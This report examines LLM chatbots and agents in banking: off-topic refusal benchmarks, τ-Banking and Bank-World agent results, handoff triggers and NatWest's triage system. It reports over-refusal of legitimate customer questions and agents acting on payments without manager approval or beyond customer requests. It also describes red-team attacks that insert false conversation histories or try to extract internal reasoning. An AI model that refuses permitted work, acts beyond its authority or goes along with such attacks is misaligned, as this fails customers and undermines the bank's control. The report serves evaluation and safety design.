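With an LLM, the firm can describe the bot's domain in ordinary language in the system prompt, the instructions that the LLM receives before the customer's first message. The LLM then determines whether a question is in scope as it generates its reply. This takes far less preparation than collecting examples for 77 intents, but it normally produces no probability to compare with a threshold, so if the bot refuses too many questions, the firm has to reword the instructions and test them again.

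Longer instructions can help a bot refuse off-topic questions, but they may also make it refuse legitimate ones. Lei and colleagues divided their assistants' prompts into eight sections and added them one at a time. With only the first section, Meta's Llama 3.3 refused 18% of plainly off-topic questions. The refusal rate rose to 85% with six sections, then fell to 71% with all eight. The largest increase came with the fifth section, which in BankHelper's prompt deals with attempts at manipulation. The fourth section, a list of forbidden behaviour, made much less difference.

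A model from the French company Mistral already refused 89% of off-topic questions with one section, and almost all of them with eight. But the share of legitimate questions it accepted fell from 91% to 72%.

Many firms add a separate topic classifier to check each message before the main LLM answers it. NatWest's triage system combines the two methods. Atreya and colleagues put the bot's role, conduct, workflow and prohibitions into separate parts of its instructions, then added input controls that block unauthorised product requests. They reported over 98% accuracy at detecting hate speech and attempts to override the bot's instructions. They gave no separate figure for product requests, so it is unclear how often that control blocks legitimate ones.

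A separate classifier can again give the bank a score and a threshold, and the bank can test the classifier in isolation. If it reads only the latest message, a customer can't use a long conversation to influence its decision, but it will also miss the context. For example, "How many can I save?", the question about payees from Ryt Bank's assistant, could look like a question about savings. A second check can also block more legitimate questions. If each check wrongly blocks 3% of them and their errors are independent, together they block almost 6%.

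### OffTopicEval

For OffTopicEval, which they released in September 2025, Lei and colleagues wrote system prompts for 21 assistants, including BankHelper, a travel booking bot and a medical scheduler. Each assistant received three kinds of question:

- 50 questions within its role, which it should accept
- 3,351 plainly off-topic exam questions, which it should refuse
- disguised versions of the same 3,351 questions, which it should also refuse

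Another LLM made the disguised versions by rewriting each exam question to resemble a routine task in the assistant's line of work. The full test, including translations into Chinese and Hindi, has more than 220,000 items.

The three results are the acceptance rate for in-domain questions and the refusal rates for direct and disguised off-topic ones. To get a single score, Lei and colleagues average the two refusal rates, then take the harmonic mean of that average and the acceptance rate. The harmonic mean of two numbers is twice their product divided by their sum.

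OpenAI's GPT-5 accepted 99.05% of in-domain questions and refused 98.38% of direct out-of-domain questions and 63.35% of disguised ones. Its average refusal rate was (98.38 + 63.35) / 2 = 80.87%. Its score is the harmonic mean of the acceptance and refusal rates, 2 × 99.05 × 80.87 / (99.05 + 80.87) = 89.04. A bot that accepts everything or refuses everything would score zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 50.

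The results for the closed models, in English, were:

| Model | Score | In-domain accepted (%) | Direct off-topic refused (%) | Disguised off-topic refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.45 | 99.81 | 95.14 | 95.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.09 | 94.76 | 99.90 | 99.19 |
| GPT-5 | 89.04 | 99.05 | 98.38 | 63.35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 79.90 | 96.67 | 98.86 | 37.32 |
| GPT-4o mini | 77.07 | 64.76 | 97.62 | 92.68 |
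| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 60.05 | 99.90 | 7.90 | 77.96 |

The smaller models failed in different ways. GPT-4o mini refused more than a third of legitimate questions. Claude 3.5 Haiku accepted nearly all of them, but also answered 92% of the direct exam questions. Flash-Lite handled both kinds of question well, but failed when the exam questions were disguised. Smaller models are cheaper and faster, which makes them attractive for a busy customer service bot, but a bank would need to know which of these faults its model had.

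Among the open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, a Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba that reasons before it answers scored highest, at 88.64, but refused 18% of legitimate questions. A Mistral model scored 79.96 and refused 27% of them. Llama 3.3 accepted 99.62% of legitimate questions but scored 53.93 because it refused only 4.21% of the disguised questions.

A bank should not choose a model by the score, which is only a convenient summary. Suppose customers send 1,000 messages, of which 950 are in the domain, 50 are plainly off-topic and none are disguised. If each needless referral costs £6 and each off-topic answer costs £60, GPT-5's mistakes would cost about £103, Claude Opus 4.1's about £157 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's about £302. GPT-5's mistakes cost the least even though it has the lowest score of the three, because disguised questions make up half of the refusal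 average but don't occur in this example. The order could change again with different costs or customers.

### What reminders gained and cost

Lei and colleagues tried placing two short instructions for the model after the customer's message. The first was to forget the text above and focus on the system prompt. The second was to reduce the question to its simplest form before deciding whether to respond, which should remove any wording that disguises it.

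Reminding Llama 3.3 of its system prompt raised its refusal of disguised questions from 4% to 85%, while its acceptance of legitimate ones fell by little more than a percentage point. Its score rose from about 54 to 95. GPT-5 had less room to improve. According to the table of results, simplifying the question raised its score to 92.17 and the system prompt reminder raised it to 91.89, but the paper's text swaps these two figures.

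The same reminder reduced Flash-Lite's acceptance of legitimate questions much more, from 97% to 57%. It raised refusals of disguised questions from 37% to 94%, but the model's score fell to 71.44. Simplification gave a higher score, 83.57, although it still cut acceptance to 82%. In Hindi, the system prompt reminder reduced the Mistral model's acceptance of legitimate questions from 67% to 19%. A bank that tested the reminder only in English could fail to notice that its bot was refusing most legitimate questions in Hindi.

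Lei and colleagues also trained a small Qwen model on 2,000 examples to tell the two kinds of question apart, but its score fell from 50.92 to 8.89.

One failure can also lead to others. Llama 3.3, acting as a human resources assistant, refused 99.6% of direct off-topic questions, but only 53% after it had answered a single disguised one. Starting a new session after a suspicious message might therefore help, but it would also lose the record of the conversation that a legitimate customer needs.

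### How relevant are exam questions to a bank?

OffTopicEval takes its off-topic questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions on subjects such as anatomy, astronomy and law. Their advantage is that nearly everyone would agree they are off-topic for a bank, but a bank would suffer little harm if its bot answered one about astronomy.

A customer is more likely to write, "My savings account pays 1%. Would I do better in one of your funds?" The message is about her account, uses the bank's vocabulary and isn't disguised. The bot may give her the interest rate but not a recommendation. Questions like this are largely missing from the benchmark, partly because Lei and colleagues kept an in-domain question only if all three people who checked it agreed that it belonged. This makes the scoring reliable but removes the questions a bank would find hardest to classify.

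Lei and colleagues argue that an assistant that answers a forbidden but harmless question has lost control, so it may break more serious rules too. Failure on such questions is therefore a good reason to worry, but success is less reassuring, because a model can identify a question about astronomy as off-topic and still fail to distinguish information about a fund from advice.

A bot may also know the right answer but not be permitted to give it. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant in clinical research software for a diagnosis. The reply could breach regulations or professional norms even if it is technically correct. In the cost calculation above, p must therefore be the probability that an answer is both right and permitted.

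### Tests closer to financial advice

The models in OffTopicEval date from 2025 or earlier, and the large companies have since released newer ones. Several studies from 2026 test boundaries that matter more to a financial firm, though mostly with small or older models.

*RoleFUZZER* (Ghate, Saxon and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models keep to a role when ordinary users put pressure on them. Claude Haiku 4.5 and two open-weight models played five roles, including a financial adviser with limits on what it could advise. Another LLM played users with plausible backgrounds and goals, in 240 conversations for each model and role. Across the roles, failures were concentrated where the model had to withhold help that the user was asking for, such as a quick recommendation. A bank's bot faces the same pressure when a customer asks which fund to buy, even if the customer isn't trying to trick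 it.

Some finance-specific filters look for a different kind of problem. The labelling instructions for *FinGuard* (2026) count a query as unsafe if it seeks help with breaking financial regulations, bypassing controls or doing something illegal. The customer comparing her savings account with a fund isn't asking for any of this, so her question would presumably count as safe. *FinGuard* labels the reply separately, which is useful here because an innocent question can receive a reply the bank isn't allowed to give.

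A chatbot may also drift into giving advice over several replies. Li, Williams and colleagues, who work for the investment company BlackRock, studied conversations in which no single message amounts to advice but the whole conversation might (*Between the Lines*, 2026). In one example, a user asks about high-yield bonds, then volatile markets, managing risk and finally diversification. Each reply is general, but together they might suggest a strategy for that user.

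The detector was an LLM that read the complete conversation. Without examples, it caught 92% of the advice in short conversations that built up to an explicit recommendation. When the advice was spread across the conversation, it caught 54% in short conversations and 42% in long ones. Giving it six similar conversations as examples raised the last two figures to 83% and 84%. Its confidence was often high even when it was wrong, so a bank could not rely on that confidence to decide which cases to refer.

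These results are weaker evidence than they look, because LLMs wrote the conversations and an LLM rather than a lawyer decided which of them contained advice. The bond conversation could pass for ordinary investor education, and a bank that blocked every conversation like it could say little about investing. Li and colleagues also did not report a false-alarm rate. A detector that flagged every conversation would catch 100% of the advice, so without that rate readers cannot tell how much over-refusal came with the improvement.

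Huyut (2026), in *The Harness Is the Model*, tested four open-weight models as the assistant of a simulated bank, with a rulebook and tools for tasks such as refunds and transfers. In the basic set-up, the models did something forbidden in 9.6% of cases and failed to do something required in 1.6%. When a second copy of the same model reviewed each action and message before it went ahead, forbidden conduct fell to 6.4% with no increase in over-refusal, but the system processed about 1.8 times as much text.

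A bank could therefore reduce over-answering without refusing more legitimate requests, at least with these models and rules. The rules were clearer than the line between information and advice. One rule, for example, barred complex investments until the customer had passed a check, and the models got every such case right in the basic set-up.

The models were right in only 67% of cases involving the 14-day limit for cancelling a loan, with or without a reviewer, probably because the reviewer was a second copy of the model and made the same errors in counting days. Ordinary code can count the days correctly. The LLM then only has to recognise that the customer wants to cancel her loan, and the bank's software decides whether she is still allowed to.

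## Producing an answer and checking that it is right

After accepting a question, a bot can select a curated answer, write one from the bank's documents, or use a tool (a function in the bank's software that reads or changes account data). Any of these can go wrong, even when the question is clearly within the bot's domain.

### How answers go wrong

Suppose Helen asks what her bank charges when she uses her debit card abroad. The usual fee is 3%, but her premium account has none. A bot with curated answers may match her question to the wrong intent and give her the cost of sending money abroad. If it matches the right one, the approved answer may be out of date because the bank raised the fee last month and nobody updated the text. Or the text may be current but still wrong for Helen, because whoever wrote it was thinking of ordinary accounts.

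Routine maintenance fixes many outdated answers. Bank of America refreshes Ask Merrill's answers every year and updates them in between, according to American Banker, and it has updated Erica 75,000 times. An outdated curated answer misleads every customer who receives it, but staff who find it can correct it for everyone with one edit.

A bot that writes its answers from retrieved documents can also use an outdated page. It is more likely to miss Helen's exception if the premium account's terms are in a separate document. If the software passes the ten closest passages to the LLM and the premium terms rank eleventh, the LLM never receives them. The LLM may also add a sentence that no document supports, such as a promise that cash withdrawals are free.

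A tool can look up Helen's account type and the fee that applies to it, so the bot can account for the exception. But the bot has to call the right tool with the right details. If Helen complains about a fee, an AI agent might refund the wrong one, or refund the right one twice. It might then describe the refund to her accurately, even though the refund was a mistake.

### Comparing a reply with its sources

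A bank can have software check a generated reply before the customer sees it. One common method splits the reply into separate claims and uses a second model to check whether the retrieved passages support each claim, contradict it or don't mention it. For example, "We charge 3% on purchases abroad, and cash withdrawals are free" contains two claims. If the fee page confirms the 3% but doesn't mention withdrawals, the system can delete the second claim, have the LLM rewrite the reply, or pass the customer to a person. Ordinary code can compare figures and dates more reliably than a model can.

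The checking model also makes mistakes. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 replies contain an unsupported claim, and that the check catches 90% of these but also flags 3% of the sound replies. It would block 18 bad replies and about 29 sound ones, and let two bad replies through. If a bank sent every blocked reply to staff for review, they would mostly be approving sound replies.

This kind of check cannot catch an error in the source, because it only compares the reply with the source. If the fee page still shows last year's 2.5%, the check will pass a reply that quotes 2.5% and reject one that quotes the correct 3%. It can also miss omissions. The fee page fully supports the statement "We charge 3% on purchases abroad", and the check could find it wrong for Helen only if it had the premium terms that the search missed. The bank has to deal with these faults elsewhere, for example by putting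 expiry dates on documents or by taking fees from the live system that charges them.

Software can also check an action before the AI agent carries it out. *DFAH-Bench* (2026) describes gates that compare a proposed action with the bank's policy, the conversation and the results of earlier tool calls. In one example, a banking assistant knows when a referral offer expires but doesn't know today's date. Asking it to decide again may produce the same decision, but won't supply the date. A gate that blocked every referral would prevent referrals after the offer had expired, but would also block those that customers were entitled to. *DFAH-Bench* therefore measures permission, task completion and cost separately.

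### A simulated bank with 698 documents

The *DFAH-Bench* experiment used a simulated bank that has become a common test for this kind of work. Shi, Zytek and colleagues introduced it as τ-Banking in *τ-Knowledge* (March 2026). Its 698 documents cover 21 product categories and include both the terms customers see and the internal procedures staff follow. LLMs generated a consistent set of products and rules, then wrote them up as separate articles, so the facts about one account may be spread over several documents.

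The 97 tasks include disputing a transaction, replacing a card and choosing an account. Another LLM plays the customer, following a script that depends on what the AI agent does. In one script, if the agent freezes all three of the customer's debit cards, the customer finds one of them in a jacket pocket. On average, a task requires information from 18.6 documents and takes 9.5 tool calls, and the longest takes 33. The agent starts with 14 tools. It can use another 51 only if it finds them in the documents, so if it misses a procedure, it usually can't carry it out by guessing.

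Some of the documents are deliberately out of date. In one task, the owner of a design studio wants a business checking account and a savings account. Several accounts meet her requirements, so the right choice depends on the bank's current promotions. The documents include notices for the November promotions and for the October ones, which ended two days before the conversation. An AI agent that relies on an October notice opens the wrong account, even though a real document supports its recommendation.

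To score a task, the benchmark compares the bank's database at the end of the conversation with the correct final state, and it gives no partial credit. This method is objective, but it is much better at measuring what the AI agent did than what it told the customer. An AI agent could misstate a fee and still pass if it left the accounts correct.

Two reviewers checked each task and confirmed that the AI agent could complete it using the documents provided. The simulated customers were fairly reliable, making an error serious enough to spoil the task in only four of 194 sampled conversations.

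### The lost wallet

In one task, a customer thinks he has lost his wallet, which held the debit cards for two accounts. In the conversation that Shi and colleagues published, GPT-5.2 looked up the procedures and offered to freeze both cards. The customer agreed and gave his email address, date of birth and telephone number. GPT-5.2 checked his identity, found the card-freezing tool in the documents and used it on both cards. It also found that he had a credit card and asked whether that was in the wallet too. It was, so GPT-5.2 ordered a replacement.

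The customer then reported that the wallet was definitely gone and asked for new debit cards. He could replace the card for one account at once, but for his more basic account he had to wait 48 hours after cancelling the card before ordering another. The AI agent read the recent transactions on both accounts, unfroze the cards, cancelled them and ordered one replacement. It presumably had to unfreeze the cards before the software would cancel them. When the new card arrived, the customer came back and the AI agent activated it.

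The customer first asked to freeze the cards, and a simpler bot might have stopped there. To do the rest, the AI agent had to find the rules for each account, apply them in the right order and change its plan when he gave it new facts.

### Finding the documents and following them

Most attempts at these tasks failed. Each model attempted every task four times in each set-up, making 388 attempts per set-up. GPT-5.2 did best, completing 25.52% of them when it could search the documents with file commands. The table gives each model's results with this kind of search and with the necessary documents placed in its instructions. "All four" is the share of tasks that the model completed in all four attempts.

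| Model | Searching: average (%) | Searching: all four (%) | Documents provided: average (%) | Documents provided: all four (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 25.52 | 9.28 | 32.73 | 18.56 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24.74 | 9.28 | 39.69 | 26.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22.42 | 10.31 | 33.76 | 19.59 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 20.62 | 4.12 | 36.34 | 19.59 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.72 | 4.12 | 33.25 | 13.40 |
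| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 11.60 | 2.06 | 15.72 | 6.19 |

When the models had to search, none succeeded in all four trials on more than 13.40% of the tasks. GPT-5.2 reached that figure with a different set-up, a vector search like the one at Ryt Bank.

Search caused some of the failures, since giving Claude Opus 4.5 the necessary documents raised its average by 15 percentage points. But it still failed 60% of the time with those documents, so better search alone wouldn't fix most of the failures. Finding more of the necessary text didn't guarantee a better result either. With file commands, Claude Opus 4.5 found about 62% of it and GPT-5.2 about 46%, yet GPT-5.2 completed slightly more tasks.

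GPT-5.2 scored only 11.86% when given the complete manual, less than half its score when it searched with file commands. Without any documents, no model exceeded 2.4%, so the models could not have been relying on general knowledge of banking.

Shi and colleagues used LLMs to explain the failed attempts and group them by cause. The largest of the four groups they described, about 23% of failures, involved inefficient search or unjustified assumptions. For example, when a customer asked which account had the best referral bonus, many AI agents assumed he meant credit cards. In another 14.5%, the AI agent misjudged how products interact, for instance by recommending a savings account with a promotional boost when another account's ordinary rate was higher.

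About 5% of failures came from doing things in the wrong order. In one case, a customer wants to dispute a transaction and raise her credit limit, but the bank automatically rejects a higher limit while a dispute is pending. Many AI agents handled the requests in the order she made them. A check that compared each action with its own document could easily approve both, because the problem only appears when the two documents are read together.

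In roughly 4%, the AI agent believed a customer whose claim contradicted the records. One customer said the bank had approved all his disputes and asked for the money, although the system had just shown that one was still under review.

The scores are low partly because the tasks are long. An AI agent that got each of 9.5 steps right 87% of the time, with independent mistakes, would complete about 27% of tasks, which is close to GPT-5.2's score. The tasks are also deliberately difficult, and a real bank gets many more questions about balances and opening hours than requests to reorganise four accounts, so a score of 25% doesn't mean that three in four customers would get bad service. The score still suggests that a bank should be cautious about giving an LLM complicated requests, which are the ones customers most need help with.

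### Scores in late 2026

Newer models do much better on τ-Banking, although the best published score is still only about 50%. Sierra, which developed the benchmark and sells AI agents for customer service, reported in its *τ-knowledge* update that GPT-5.5 scored 37.4% and completed 20.6% of tasks in all four trials. At the start of December 2026, the leaders on Artificial Analysis' independent ranking, the *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, were Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max at 51.3%, xAI's Grok 4.6 at 50.7% and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 at 50.5%.

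Some of this rise may come from changes to the test. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) adopted a version with updated tasks and a fix to the grader, which had misjudged some conversations that recovered from a setback. In September, it replaced the benchmark in its main index with a broader test of business software. Artificial Analysis's top three models on τ-Banking don't include the newest models from OpenAI or Anthropic, so 51.3% may not be the best that current models can do.

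According to Sierra, the stronger models keep searching as the conversation develops, while the weakest search only once, at the beginning. GPT-5.5 made about nine searches per task, compared with 19 for GPT-5.2, because its searches were more precise. Many models completed the request correctly but then did something the customer hadn't asked for, such as filing a fraud dispute as well as ordering a replacement card.

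*Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) found similar weaknesses in models from late 2026. Its 50 tasks, set at two simulated banks, are work for bank employees rather than conversations with customers. On tasks that arrived in a single message, completion rates ranged from 34% for Grok 4.7 to 55% for GPT-6.1 Sol. On tasks where a simulated manager supplied information and changed the instructions along the way, completion rates ranged from 36.5% to 44%, with Claude Opus 5.5 highest.

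All four models made the same mistake. The AI agent had to credit a customer for two returns and collect a processing fee on each. In 27 of 32 attempts, it deducted the fees from the credits and then charged them again separately, which usually left the customer $344.20 short. Each step looked reasonable by itself, but the AI agents didn't check their combined effect.

Nine of the tasks required the manager's approval for a payment or similar action. In 41 of the 255 attempts in which the AI agent took the action, it had no approval or used a different amount from the approved one. Grok 4.7 had no such failures. Ordinary software could prevent this by refusing any payment that doesn't match an approval on record.

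Unfinished work would be harder to prevent. In the single-message tasks, the models reached the right main decision in 574 attempts but left some of the required actions undone in 173 of those (30%). For example, a customer might get a correct explanation of her refund but not the money.

### Why the average can mislead

Two AI agents could both average 25.52% but differ greatly in consistency. If one completes the same quarter of the tasks every time and fails the rest, it also scores about 25% for success in all four trials. If the other has a roughly one-in-four chance at every task, its probability of completing a given task four times running is 0.2552⁴, or about 0.4%.

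A bank could make good use of the predictable AI agent by giving it only the requests it always completes, but it couldn't safely give the erratic one any requests. GPT-5.2's result was between the two, at 9.28% (nine of the 97 tasks).

For this reason Shi and colleagues report a measure called pass^k, the probability that an AI agent completes a task in all of k independent trials. If it completes a task in c of n trials, the estimate for that task is the number of ways to choose k of the successes divided by the number of ways to choose k of the trials:

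C(c, k) / C(n, k)

The benchmark then averages this over all the tasks. Suppose an AI agent completes a task in three of four trials. Its pass^1 for that task is 3/4. Of the six pairs of trials, three contain two successes, so its pass^2 is 3/6. Its pass^4 is zero. The more familiar measure, pass@k, counts a task as passed if the AI agent succeeds at least once in k trials. That is useful for a programmer who can pick the best of several drafts, but not for a customer who asks her bank to cancel a card.

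In the *Bank-World* tasks with a manager, Grok 4.7 completed 22 of 25 at least once in eight attempts, more than any other model, but it completed none of them every time. GPT-6.1 Sol completed only 14 at least once, but completed five on all eight attempts. A test that allowed repeated attempts would favour Grok, but a bank would probably prefer Sol for its consistency. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) similarly requires models to solve elementary tasks consistently across repeated runs and closely related variants.

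### Helping an AI agent follow a procedure

A bank can make a procedure easier to follow by removing the parts that don't apply to the customer. A written workflow with ten yes-or-no decisions has up to 1,024 possible paths, but the customer's record often settles many of those decisions in advance. *Agent WARPP* (Mazzolenis and Zhang, 2025) describes a system built at Vanguard that trims the workflow while the customer proves her identity. One component checks her security code while another looks up her details and deletes the irrelevant branches and tools, before an AI agent starts on the workflow.

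They compared this with a single AI agent that had the complete workflow, using 50 simulated customers for each task and three models from 2024. They measured how often the AI agent took exactly the right steps in the right order. This rate rose from 73% to 97% for changing an address, from 85% to 91% for withdrawing retirement funds, and from 16% to 56% for a more complicated hospital payment task.

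For the address change, most of the improvement came from dividing the work between components, which brought success to 89% before any trimming. For the hospital payment, all of the improvement came from trimming. But with the model Llama 3, trimming reduced success at retirement withdrawals from 94% to 80%, and some of the trimmed workflows had lost recommended steps. If the software deletes a step that a customer needs, the bank again has the problem of a missed exception.

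Those models are now old. In the more recent *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) used their own company's memory software to have AI agents learn from their mistakes on τ-Banking. After a failed attempt, the agent received the correct sequence of actions and wrote itself a "when this happens, do that" rule, which it could look up later. Over four trials, Claude Sonnet 5's average rose from 24.8% to 39.7%.

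This probably overstates what a bank would gain, because the AI agent was retested on the same 97 tasks, with the correct solutions to its earlier failures in its notes. Real customers seldom repeat a case exactly. The feedback was also always correct. A bank could take its corrections from the human agents who resolve failed conversations, but the software would also learn their mistakes. When the open-weight model Mistral Large was told only whether each attempt had succeeded, its score rose to 1.6 times the original, compared with 2.6 times with full corrections.

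### Curated or generated answers?

Bank of America argues for curated answers mainly on grounds of accuracy. Gopalkrishnan told American Banker that the most popular LLMs now avoid hallucination 98% of the time, but added, "Can I be wrong 2% in telling a customer something? The answer is no." If 40% of Erica's 1.9 million daily interactions begin with a typed question, a 2% error rate would mean about 15,000 wrong answers a day.

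In American Banker's *'The data has to be perfect'*, the bank's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, recalled an early attempt to put a less restricted system, Google search, in the app. A customer who asked "What's my balance?" might get a picture of a scale or a yoga class. Moynihan said the bank keeps Erica constrained enough to give the right answers.

Another argument for the older technology, from the consultant Steven Ramirez, is that a bank can validate it, track whether its performance changes, and expect the same answer to the same question nearly every time. He said an LLM might give five different answers if asked five times. Some of that variation is harmless, since there are many ways to state a fee, but it matters when the facts or the recommendation change. It also makes complaints harder to investigate, because staff may not be able to reproduce the reply the customer received.

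A University of Georgia study found substantial variation of this kind in general-purpose assistants, Peat (2026) reported for the university in *Should a chatbot manage your bank account?* Researchers asked seven assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, the same three questions about emergency savings, retirement withdrawals and investing $300,000, changing only the race and gender of the person asking. ChatGPT, Copilot and DeepSeek recommended larger emergency funds for women and African Americans than for white people and men. Meta AI suggested safer portfolios for women.

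The advice was broadly sound. All seven assistants recommended that everyone withdraw the traditional 4% of retirement savings a year. But a customer's choice of assistant could make a considerable difference. Claude recommended an emergency fund of $37,500, about $10,000 more than the average of the others.

None of this measures the accuracy of a bank's own bot. A closed-domain bot should refuse to recommend a portfolio and should take its facts from the bank's documents. The study is more relevant to a bank that plans to let an LLM give guidance. That bank would be wise to run the same test, changing only the customer's race or gender, and to repeat each prompt several times, since replies to the same prompt can differ.

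Gopalkrishnan's 2% counts only hallucinations, which weakens it as an argument against LLMs, because a chatbot with curated answers can also give a customer the answer to a different question. The best classifiers on Banking77 mislabelled almost 7% of queries, and Fifth Third says Jeanie recognises intents correctly about 90% of the time. Both figures imply that more than 2% of messages are misread. The executives did not give American Banker a measured error rate for Erica, so readers cannot tell whether it meets the standard Gopalkrishnan sets for LLMs.

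Misread intents are also easier for customers to spot than hallucinations. A customer who asks about a card fee and gets an answer about international transfers can see that the bot has misunderstood, but an invented fee looks just like a real one. A bank could therefore reasonably accept more misread intents than hallucinations, but it should count both.

The main objection to curated answers is that staff can only prepare for questions they foresee. Ramirez also acknowledged that LLMs can draw inferences about new situations, while a system of fixed rules can't. Suppose a customer is waiting for a replacement card when a thief steals her handbag, and she wants to know whether to cancel the card that hasn't arrived. Even Erica's 700 intents may not include that question. The bot might pass her to a person, which takes some staff time, or send the approved standard answer about stolen cards,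 which doesn't deal with her problem.

Human agents also make mistakes, so demanding perfection from a bot may leave customers with a person who is wrong more often. A bank could compare their error rates by giving staff and the bot the same sample of real questions and having experts mark the answers without knowing their source. None of the benchmarks or bank figures described here make this comparison. The reviewers of τ-Banking confirmed that a careful person could complete each task, but did not measure how often a busy employee would. Ryt Bank reports a hallucination rate of under 1.5% for its live bot, but this doesn't include other kinds of wrong answers.

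A bank can keep curated answers for common questions where the wording matters and try generated answers where it has nothing prepared. Bank of America is exploring something similar with its own employees. Erica for Employees has about 614 workflows, mostly for computer problems. American Banker reported that the bank's developers were testing AI agents for questions those workflows don't cover, while working out how to verify an answer before an employee acts on it. Moynihan expects free-form AI agents to replace Erica someday, though he gave American Banker no date.

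## Passing the customer to a human agent

A handoff can fail because the bot doesn't detect that the customer needs a person, or because it sends the customer to a telephone menu, a long queue or an office closed for the night.

### What should trigger a handoff

A bank's bot may need to hand over for any of seven reasons:

| Trigger | How software detects it | How detection fails |
|---|---|---|
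| Out-of-domain question | A topic classifier, or scope rules in the LLM's instructions | It misses questions that resemble supported ones |
| Low confidence | The probability of the best intent falls below a threshold | The classifier is confident about a wrong intent |
| Repeated failure | A count of rephrased questions or repeated replies | The customer gives up before the count reaches the limit |
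| Explicit request | Phrases such as "speak to someone" | It misses "is anybody there?" and reacts to "my estate agent" |
| Vulnerability or distress | Disclosures, or wording that suggests strong emotion | Some people stay polite in a crisis, and others swear about a minor delay |
| Suspected fraud | The customer's report, combined with transaction data | The customer trusts the fraudster and reports nothing |
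| Action that needs human authority | A rule in the bank's software, such as a limit on fee waivers | The bot promises the action before it reaches the rule |

Limits on the chatbot's authority are the easiest handoff rules to enforce, because ordinary code can block the action and start the handoff. Fraud is much harder to detect when the customer doesn't suspect it. A customer who reports a payment she doesn't recognise gives an obvious signal. But if a fraudster has persuaded her to move her savings, she will ask for an ordinary transfer, and he may have told her to lie about the reason. The best evidence may then be a new payee and an unusually large amount, which the bot can detect only if it has access to the bank's transaction monitoring.

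Vulnerability is too common to trigger a handover by itself. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, recognises four causes: limited capability, such as poor digital skills; low financial resilience; ill health; and events such as bereavement or job loss. The Payments Association's *How AI-powered banking tools are failing vulnerable customers* reported an April 2026 survey of 2,000 British adults in which 59% met at least one of these criteria. A bot therefore has to look for signs that a customer needs different help at that moment, such as a mention that her husband has just died.

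Stevens (2026), in *What connects broccoli, AI and good practice?*, reported that mystery shoppers for the charity Money and Mental Health found that some banks, at least in their service as a whole, recognised signs of vulnerability and sent customers to the right team more quickly. But many customers in difficulty may give no sign at all, since someone who closes the app leaves no distressed message for the software to detect. In the Payments Association's survey, 17% of vulnerable adults had left a banking or payment task incomplete, compared with 5% of others.

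### NatWest's triage system

Fraud, scams and disputes can look alike to a customer. In a fraud, somebody else usually makes the payment. In a scam, somebody tricks the customer into making it. In a dispute, the customer disagrees with a merchant. Different teams handle these cases, and a telephone menu has to sort the calls before anyone has asked the customer what happened.

The system that Atreya and colleagues described in May 2026 questions the customer before classifying the case. It uses ready-made LLMs from companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic without further training, and includes NatWest's policies in their instructions.

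To test the guardrails, staff attacked the system through a web page like the one customers would use. Their attacks included inserting false conversation histories and trying to extract the system's internal reasoning. The team fixed the weaknesses and replayed the attacks. The output guardrails identified hallucinated content with more than 95% accuracy. The guardrails also had to let through accusations relevant to a case, such as "my brother stole my card", because a fraud team needs that information.

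NatWest had no labelled chat logs to test the classification on, so the researchers simulated the customers. They gave an LLM the transcript of a real telephone call, the caller's characteristics and the transaction details from the old case, and told it to play that customer. They ran about 3,000 such cases and compared accuracy with that of the bank's old telephone menu:

| Model | Gain in accuracy over the menu | 95% confidence interval |
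|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3 | 20.0% | 16.0 to 23.8 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 21.3% | 17.5 to 25.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 27.7% | 26.5 to 33.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 28.4% | 24.8 to 31.4 |
| GPT-5 | 30.6% | 27.1 to 33.9 |

The intervals for the best three models overlap, so GPT-5's lead over the other two may be chance.

These are relative gains, and Atreya and colleagues do not give the accuracy of either system. If the menu sent 50% of cases to the right team, a 30.6% relative gain would raise that to about 65%. If it sent 70% to the right team, the same gain would raise that to about 91%. A bank could reasonably rely on a system with 91% accuracy to sort its cases, but one with 65% accuracy would still misdirect about a third of them.

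The gain was also smaller when people played the customers. The bank's experts tested the system over three rounds, and its accuracy was 16.0% above the menu's. Atreya and colleagues report that the simulated customers' wording resembled that of real callers, but the simulated customers may have been easier to question. A frightened person typing on a phone may leave out facts they would tell a sympathetic employee. The paper describes the system as deployed, but none of its results come from live customers.

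The experts also gave conversations yes-or-no ratings for qualities such as compliance, factual accuracy and empathy, as did GPT-4.1. They agreed with GPT-4.1 79% to 92% of the time on the more objective qualities, but only about 60% of the time on empathy and customer frustration. The lower figure may be little better than chance, since two raters who each answered "yes" to a random 70% of conversations would agree 58% of the time. Atreya and colleagues accept that people may need to check emotionally difficult cases.

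The separate LLM component that decides when to hand over to a human agent achieved precision and recall above 90% in all the main situations. The test used a set of trigger phrases, so the result shows that the component recognises customers who say roughly what the bank expects. The result is weaker evidence that it recognises customers who are in trouble but don't say so.

### What 90% precision and recall would mean

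Precision is the share of handoffs that were needed, and recall is the share of needed handoffs that the bot made. Suppose a bot has 1,000,000 conversations, of which 50,000 need a person, and that its precision and recall are both 90%:

| | Bot hands over | Bot carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Customer needs a person | 45,000 | 5,000 |
| Customer does not | 5,000 | 945,000 |

Needless transfers and missed transfers are equally common here but affect different people. The bank pays staff to handle the 5,000 needless transfers, and everyone else in the queue waits a little longer. Missed transfers mostly harm the 5,000 customers who needed a person and didn't reach one. Some will telephone instead, which also costs the bank money, but others will give up or stay stuck in a loop of unhelpful chatbot replies.

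If a needless transfer costs £6 and a missed one costs £60, needless transfers cost £30,000 in total and missed ones cost £300,000. The bank should therefore make the bot hand over more readily. If this raises recall to 98% but lowers precision to 70%, the bot makes 70,000 handoffs, of which 21,000 are needless, and misses 1,000 customers who need an agent. The total cost falls from £330,000 to £186,000, provided the bank has the staff to answer 20,000 more conversations.

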